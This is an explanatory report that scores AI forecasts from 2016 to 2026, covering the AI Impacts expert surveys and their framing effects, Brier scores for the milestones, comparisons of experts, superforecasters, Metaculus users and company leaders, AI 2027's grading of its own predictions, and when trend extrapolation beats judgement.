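### The same goal, dated decades apart

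If respondents make up a number on the spot, small changes in wording should change it. The survey asked its questions in two forms, and the answers differed between them for many individual tasks and by more for AI in general. In 2016, respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task gave a median of 40 years. Those asked for the probability that this would happen within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

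Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in their 2019 survey. The fixed-probability form produced predicted waits about 43% shorter than the fixed-years form, after allowing for respondents' backgrounds. The paper reports 57%, but that is the coefficient on a logarithmic scale, and e^−0.57 is about 0.57, a reduction of 43%. Zhang and colleagues caution that none of their results on what predicts people's dates would stay statistically significant after a correction for testing many factors at once.

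An even larger gap opens when the question concerns occupations instead of tasks. Adamczewski gives the raw medians for the 2023 survey:

| Goal | 50% chance, fixed-probability form | Longest period in the fixed-years form |
|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 20 years | 50% within 40 years |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 70 years | 10% within 50 years |

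Respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people before they could automate every occupation. This order makes little sense, because occupations are made up of tasks. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large, although differences in the definitions and in the lead-up to the questions may explain part of it. Respondents were asked about all occupations only after estimating when several particular jobs would be automated, which may have made them think of jobs that seem hard to automate.

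Alexander suspects that most respondents had no settled view. Many worked on narrow problems such as computer vision or robot arms and may never have thought about the question in these terms. He compares them with the public in a 2010 poll, where more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals".

The averages also don't show how sharply respondents disagreed. Adamczewski shows that for the years 2080 and 2100, one large group thought the automation of every occupation almost certain and another thought it almost impossible. He prefers to combine the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Journalists usually quote 2047 from the same survey, because they report the question about tasks far more often than the one about occupations.

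### How the dates moved from 2016 to 2024

Framing effects make any single date unreliable, but a change in the answers to an identical question still means something. Here are the 50% dates from the four rounds that AI Impacts has run:

| Survey | Every task | Wait | Every occupation | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 104 years |
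| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 56 years |

The date by which experts expected AI to match humans at every task hardly changed in the first six years, then moved 18 years earlier in just over two. If they had always predicted the same number of years ahead, the date would have moved about eight years later over the whole period, to 2069.

The overall forecast barely changed between the 2016 and 2019 surveys. Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new sample in 2019, using a slightly easier definition of human-level AI, and put the 50% date at 2060. The same method applied to the 2016 answers gave 2058. But forecasts for individual tasks had already begun to move. Of the 18 milestones in both surveys, 13 had an earlier date in 2019, even though the later survey required the achievement to be public. The date for the Putnam competition moved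 29 years earlier, and the date for publishable theorems moved 12 years earlier.

The same researchers also surveyed people who had answered in 2016 again, and could match the answers of 49 of them. In about three years, this group's date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2062 to 2076. That is far more than the three years or so expected if people habitually predicted the same number of years ahead, and it is in the opposite direction from the change in later surveys. With so few people, the shift could be chance. Comparisons between different samples still need care, because a new sample may give different answers for reasons unrelated to AI's progress.

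Zhang and colleagues also scored the forecasts early. They calculated that the 2016 respondents had expected 3.92 milestones to be met by the start of 2022, and counted two, poker and Atari, a shortfall that could be due to chance. Alexander's table has four met by the same date. It includes poker but not Atari, and adds grouping objects, video reconstruction and Python.

In October 2023 the survey went to authors from twice as many conferences, and 2,778 people replied. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the 50% date moved earlier for most of the 32 repeated tasks. If respondents had given the same number of years as in the previous round, each date would have moved about a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds and seems to have changed researchers' minds as the quieter progress between 2016 and 2022 had not. But the shift was uneven. Grace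 and colleagues give an aggregate date of 2028 or earlier for a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's, which may be no earlier than the 2016 forecast of spring 2027.

The fourth round took place in December 2024, but its results weren't published until September 2026. Portfolio reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which they analysed 1,580. The response rate had fallen to 10%, from 21% in 2016. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences used to select the sample. If these researchers expect faster progress than academics do, the survey's predicted dates are later than those of the field as a whole.

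### The ten-year forecasts in late 2026

Mid-2026, ten years after the first survey, is the natural time to score it. For 24 of the 32 tasks, one of the three median answers in the fixed-probability form is exactly ten years, so those forecasts need no rounding.

Three of the tasks require a robot: folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothes shop employee, assembling any LEGO set from the instructions without special-purpose hardware, and beating the fastest human runners on two legs over 5 km of city streets. Alexander's table describes the laundry task as matching "the best humans", which is much harder than the version respondents saw. Respondents in 2016 predicted the end of 2021 for laundry and mid-2026 for the other two. Respondents in 2022 predicted 2027 for laundry and LEGO and 2032 for the race.

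Levermore and Alexander both counted all three as unmet in 2023. Those verdicts may be out of date because robotics has advanced quickly since then, so the table below leaves the three tasks open. For LEGO and the race, this doesn't affect the Brier score because their forecasts were exactly 50%.

The table shows this report's own count as of October 2026. A question mark means the verdict is doubtful. A task counts as open if nobody has tested it properly, the evidence conflicts, or the only verdicts date from 2023.

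| Median chance by mid-2026, rounded down | Met | Not publicly met | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (9 tasks) | Poker; grouping unfamiliar objects; sorting long lists; factual questions (?) | StarCraft; Angry Birds; half of Atari games in 20 minutes (?) | Telephone banking; laundry |
| 50% (19 tasks) | Translation (?); video reconstruction; transcription (?); reading aloud (?); all Atari games (?); simple Python; open-ended questions (?); questions without definite answers; history essay; explaining a game's moves | Go with human-sized practice (?); unfamiliar game (?) | Translation from subtitled films; recognising an object from one picture; Top 40 song; named artist's song; LEGO; 5 km race; laws of a virtual world |
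| 10% or less (4 tasks) | Putnam contest (?) | Rosetta Stone translation; best-selling novel | Publishable theorems |

AI has met 15 of the 22 tasks that have a verdict. The forecasts for those 22 have a Brier score of 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The score for all 32 tasks lies between 0.25 and 0.33, depending on the verdicts for three of the ten open tasks (telephone banking, laundry and publishable theorems). The other seven had forecasts of 50%, which score the same whether or not AI met the task.

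StarCraft, Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari test and the Putnam contest each have a squared error of 0.81, and together they account for about half of the total error for the 22 tasks. The first three are games that no leading lab seems to have seriously attempted under the survey's conditions. If all three were in fact feasible, the score for the 22 would improve to 0.18. The public record therefore isn't enough to tell whether the respondents did clearly worse or clearly better than a constant forecast of 50%.

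A few of the forecasts could still prove correct if we allow for the extra year that a lab may need to build a feasible system, though the one for Angry Birds probably won't.

The respondents' confidence matched the outcomes poorly at every level. Among the tasks with a verdict, AI has achieved four of the seven they gave a 90% chance, ten of the twelve they gave 50%, and one of the three they gave 10% or less. If the 90% forecasts had been well calibrated and independent, three or more failures out of seven would happen less than 3% of the time. Counting telephone banking and laundry, which have no verdict, as successes would raise the 90% group's result only to six out of nine.

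Zhang and colleagues wanted to know which form of question gives better forecasts, and these verdicts allow a first, rough test. Both groups' ten-year forecasts are available for 11 of the tasks with a verdict, mostly language tasks. The fixed-probability group did better on these, scoring 0.18 against 0.23 for the fixed-years group. But the 11 tasks exclude the three video games, where the fixed-probability group made its worst errors, so this result is no reason to prefer that form in general.

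Counting arrivals against the 50% dates shows little lean in either direction. Eight tasks arrived more than a year early:

- video reconstruction
- transcription
- all Atari games
- simple Python
- open-ended questions
- questions without definite answers
- explaining a game's moves
- the Putnam contest

Seven milestones came more than a year late or are still unmet more than a year after their forecast dates: sorting long lists, factual questions, StarCraft, Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari test, Go with human-sized practice, and laundry, which Levermore judged unmet 14 months after its date. Another five came within about a year of their forecast dates.

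Most of the tasks that AI achieved early involve language, code or perception, while most of the late ones are games with an extra condition, such as a limit on practice or a requirement to work from the screen image. Levermore saw a similar division in 2023. Some of the games may be late only because labs chose not to work on them. That can't explain the early tasks, since a lab has to succeed at a task before it can be counted.

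## Which forecasters did better: experts, superforecasters, company leaders and trend lines

The AI Impacts surveys questioned only researchers, so they can't show whether anyone else would have done better. Comparing groups requires forecasts of the same events, or very similar ones. In such comparisons, superforecasters have expected slower AI progress than experts did, which made their forecasts of benchmark results less accurate. It is much less clear who better predicts AI's wider effects, or how company leaders compare.

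### Experts' dates and amateurs' dates

People often cite a finding that AI experts forecast no better than amateurs. It comes from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the year by which the predictor thought it 50% likely, if given, or the midpoint of a range.

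The predicted dates often differed by 50 years, but many fell a similar number of years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). They found nothing in the data to suggest that experts had any special insight. They also rejected the theory that people expect AI to arrive just before they die, because only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

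Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 comparison of experts and amateurs rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date. One of its labels, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave no reasons and amateurs who relied on experts. An expert who argued from a model therefore counted as a non-expert, and Kurzweil, Good and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

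Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by type of forecaster. AGI researchers work on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.

| Group | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups' predictions no longer look alike, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. People trying to build human-level AI expected it soonest, and AI researchers in general were more cautious.

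Neither version of the comparison measures accuracy. Only 15 of the predicted dates had passed by 2012, and all were wrong because human-level AI did not yet exist. The other predictions could not yet be checked. The failed predictions also tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a bad sign for the rest. But a 20-year prediction made in 2010 may still come true, even though the same prediction made in 1960 failed.

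*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) asked both experts and non-experts when a computer would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The non-experts' median answer was 2039, much earlier than the experts', according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). In more recent surveys, the public has expected slower progress than experts, so the public's place in the ranking may depend on the question and on who counts as the public.

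### Practised forecasters on AI and on other subjects

Metaculus users have forecast enough events for a comparison between AI and other subjects. Vasco Grilo made one in *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* (2023), using a baseline that ignores what a question is about. If s of the n resolved questions in the same category came true, the baseline gives the next one a probability of

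(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After 3 successes in 10 questions, for example, it gives 4/12, or 33%. These are the Brier scores, averaged over the time each question was open:

| Forecast | AI questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.248 | 0.247 |
| Median of Metaculus users | 0.210 | 0.127 |
| Metaculus's weighted forecast | 0.160 | 0.122 |

The baseline did no better than answering 50% every time. The weighted forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records, beat the baseline by 0.088 on AI questions and 0.125 on all questions, so its gain on AI questions was about 70% of its gain on all questions. For the plain median, the gain on AI questions was only about a third of the gain on all questions.

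Alexander reports the two gains as 0.88 and 1.25, both ten times too high, and describes the smaller as about half the larger. His "half" would be right if the weighted forecast had scored 0.182 on AI questions, the figure Metaculus staff published. Whichever figures are used, Metaculus users had some ability to predict AI, but less than they had for other topics. AI may be harder to predict, or, as Metaculus staff suspect, the site may ask harder questions about it.

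Metaculus forecasters erred in different directions on different kinds of question. The foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019, with prize money for the forecasters. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023 and found no overall tendency to forecast too high or too low. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts were also slightly high, though chance could explain that.

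This looks like evidence that AI's abilities grew faster than its effects, but Prieto doubts that some of the questions measured effects. The computing questions relied on a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts gave the actual results of the four resolved questions about AI performance an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Two of the questions were about mathematics, and both groups were far too cautious on them. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, experts gave the actual result a probability of 25% and superforecasters gave it 7.2%. On QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts, the figures were 43.5% and 20.1%.

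Yet the two groups were about equally accurate over the tournament's 38 resolved questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters must have made up the ground elsewhere, and climate technology is one likely place:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters | Experts | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable power | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
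| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in a year, tonnes | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

In both fields, the superforecasters expected less change than the specialists. That made them less accurate about AI, where progress was fast, and more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was slow. So their low forecasts for AI may reflect general caution more than a misunderstanding of the technology.

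A sample of educated members of the public did far worse than most of the tournament's participants, scoring at about their third percentile. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, whereas the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The volunteers in the AI Digest survey, which opened at the end of 2024, were unusually optimistic about the speed of AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Most said they had worked on AI or studied it, usually for five years or less. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

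| Question | When asked | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: problems from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
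| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The volunteers did well overall on benchmarks. Their forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact, and their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was somewhat high. Their forecast for Cybench was far off, partly because some of them expected companies not to publish a high score that might suggest their models could carry out attacks.

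They did worse outside the benchmarks. Even this optimistic group expected only about half the revenue that the companies achieved.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its models. The median volunteer gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much.

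Volunteers could also give a range that they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. Across the seven numerical questions, about 77% of these ranges contained it, so the volunteers were well calibrated overall. But the share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and only 58% for revenue.

People who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as people who expected it later.

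The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel has the advantage of putting the same questions to experts, superforecasters and the public. Its experts include economists, policy researchers and industry leaders as well as AI scientists, as the institute explains in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Todd, who is on the panel, compares several of its forecasts with the results:

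| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026 | All three groups' averages were well below Todd's 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most said 3 hours; Todd said 6 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most said 4% | 5.7% |
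| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters said $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The question about task length uses tests by the research organisation METR, which measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. All four forecasts in the table were too low, including those on adoption and revenue. By spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's impact.

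One of the panel's headline results can't be scored as a probability. Panellists estimated what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario as the best match for reality in 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that someone 51% sure that the share will be 30% and someone 99% sure of it would both answer 30%. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but later corrected its wording.

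The same critic objected that even the slowest of the three scenarios assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that this may have pushed people towards faster forecasts. A co-author of the report replied that panellists only had to choose the closest match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

### How AI 2027 graded itself

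*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was one of the boldest forecasts of its time. In it, AI takes over coding at the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. The scenario includes dated numbers so that people can check its predictions.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, compared its pace with that of real events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). In February 2026 they estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data. A year of change in the scenario would take about 18 months at 65% and 16 months at 75%.

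The overall figure hides large differences:

- The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- The leading AI company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.

The figure also depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the predictions. They prefer grouping them by category, which gives 58% to 66%. Counting each prediction separately gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%.

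How accurate the task-length forecast looks depends on which version is judged. Progress on METR's measure ran at 104% of the pace in a central version of the forecasters' 2025 model, which would make the forecast nearly perfect. But it ran at only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error, and that would make the forecast much too fast.

By the measure used for chess, a pace of 65% to 75% means the scenario was off by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, a small error for a forecast of this kind. The scenario also described the course of events its authors considered most likely, rather than giving a 50% date. If a forecaster thinks progress might stall for decades, the single most likely year can be well before the year by which the event has an even chance of happening. The authors should therefore have expected events to run somewhat later than the scenario.

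### Todd's ranking and its weak points

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most over the 18 months to October 2026. Experts did better but still underestimated it. He thinks company leaders were almost the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly.

The gap between experts and superforecasters has the best support, because the two groups ranked in the same order in the 2022 tournament, which had different questions and participants. But much of the evidence comes from language models' test scores, which tend to rise together, just as the 2016 survey's language milestones were reached together.

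When progress is faster than nearly everyone expects, forecasters who habitually predict rapid change will also rank near the top for accuracy. The opposite happened with driving, where sceptics came much closer than company leaders. The 18 months that Todd reviews can't show whether leaders' judgement has improved or whether they are as optimistic as before and progress happened to be fast.

His verdict on leaders is also generous. By his rule of thumb, things that leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18. At the upper end, they were off by a factor of three, which is closer to Simon and Newell's factor of four for chess than to the error in *AI 2027*. The error seems small because it added only a year to a six-month forecast, but the same factor would make a five-year forecast ten years late.

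Leaders' forecasts are harder to compare with the others because they are mostly public remarks, without probabilities, on subjects the leaders chose. Leaders can also see their companies' unreleased models, decide how much to spend on making a forecast come true, and gain from sounding confident. Anyone looking back through such remarks can find a striking success, but one success doesn't show how often they come true. Todd picks out Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who in July 2025 was one of the few people to predict AI's recent progress in mathematics, a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

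Todd and *AI 2027* both graded their own forecasts. They admit mistakes, and Todd counts two of his five formal forecasts as misses, both much too slow. But they had already argued publicly that AI might advance very quickly, and they chose which results to emphasise. Grading by an outsider who chose the questions in advance would be a better test.

The ranking of forecasters might also change if it included questions about the economy. Todd says that he and most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and that there has been none. Someone who correctly forecast rapid gains on benchmarks, but assumed they would have a large economic effect by now, would have been wrong about the economy.

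Epoch AI cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models become more impressive as quickly as optimists predict, but more useful only as quickly as sceptics predict. Revenue is an exception, because it grew faster than even the optimists in the AI Digest survey forecast. Revenue, use at work, public concern and GDP are all sometimes called AI's "real-world impact", but forecasters erred in different directions on them, so a group's accuracy on one is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

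### When trend lines beat judgement

In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all the participants' forecasts may have beaten the first rule but did not beat the second. The choice of questions helps explain this, because many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules are hard to beat on those.

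Trends are most useful when the measure has a long history and the cause of progress stays the same, as when faster computers raised chess programs' ratings. Armstrong and Sotala similarly distinguish insight from "grind", meaning progress from sustained work and money. People can forecast grind reasonably well but have little basis for saying when someone will have a new idea. Extending a trend line means assuming that progress will come from grind, or at least that insights will arrive steadily.

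The AI Digest volunteers forecast Cybench poorly partly because some of them judged by how hard the tasks seemed and ignored how quickly scores had been rising.

Extending the trend gave revenue forecasts that were too low, because growth sped up. Many of the volunteers who explained their forecasts assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year. The survey had also given them an outdated figure for OpenAI, which put the three companies' combined revenue at the end of 2024 at $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, and actual revenue grew to 4.8 times its starting level.

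SWE-bench Verified went the other way. Both the volunteers and the authors of *AI 2027* expected its fast rise to continue, and it slowed.

Trends are hardest to extrapolate when they have recently changed, because nobody can yet tell whether the change will last. AI capabilities began to improve faster in 2024. Todd writes that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend would continue, so he often forecast something halfway between the old and new trends.

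Suppose a measure has been doubling every eight months and then starts doubling every four. Over the next 16 months, it will grow fourfold if the old trend returns and sixteenfold if the new one continues. A sensible compromise for a forecaster who finds both equally likely is to predict three doublings, or eightfold growth. That will be half the true figure if the new trend continues and twice the true figure if the old one returns.

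The faster trend held, so Todd's compromise forecast was too low, as any forecast that gave much weight to the old trend would have been. By the end of 2025 he had adopted the faster trend, and he says his forecasts have been more accurate since. His forecasts will be too high if the trend slows again.
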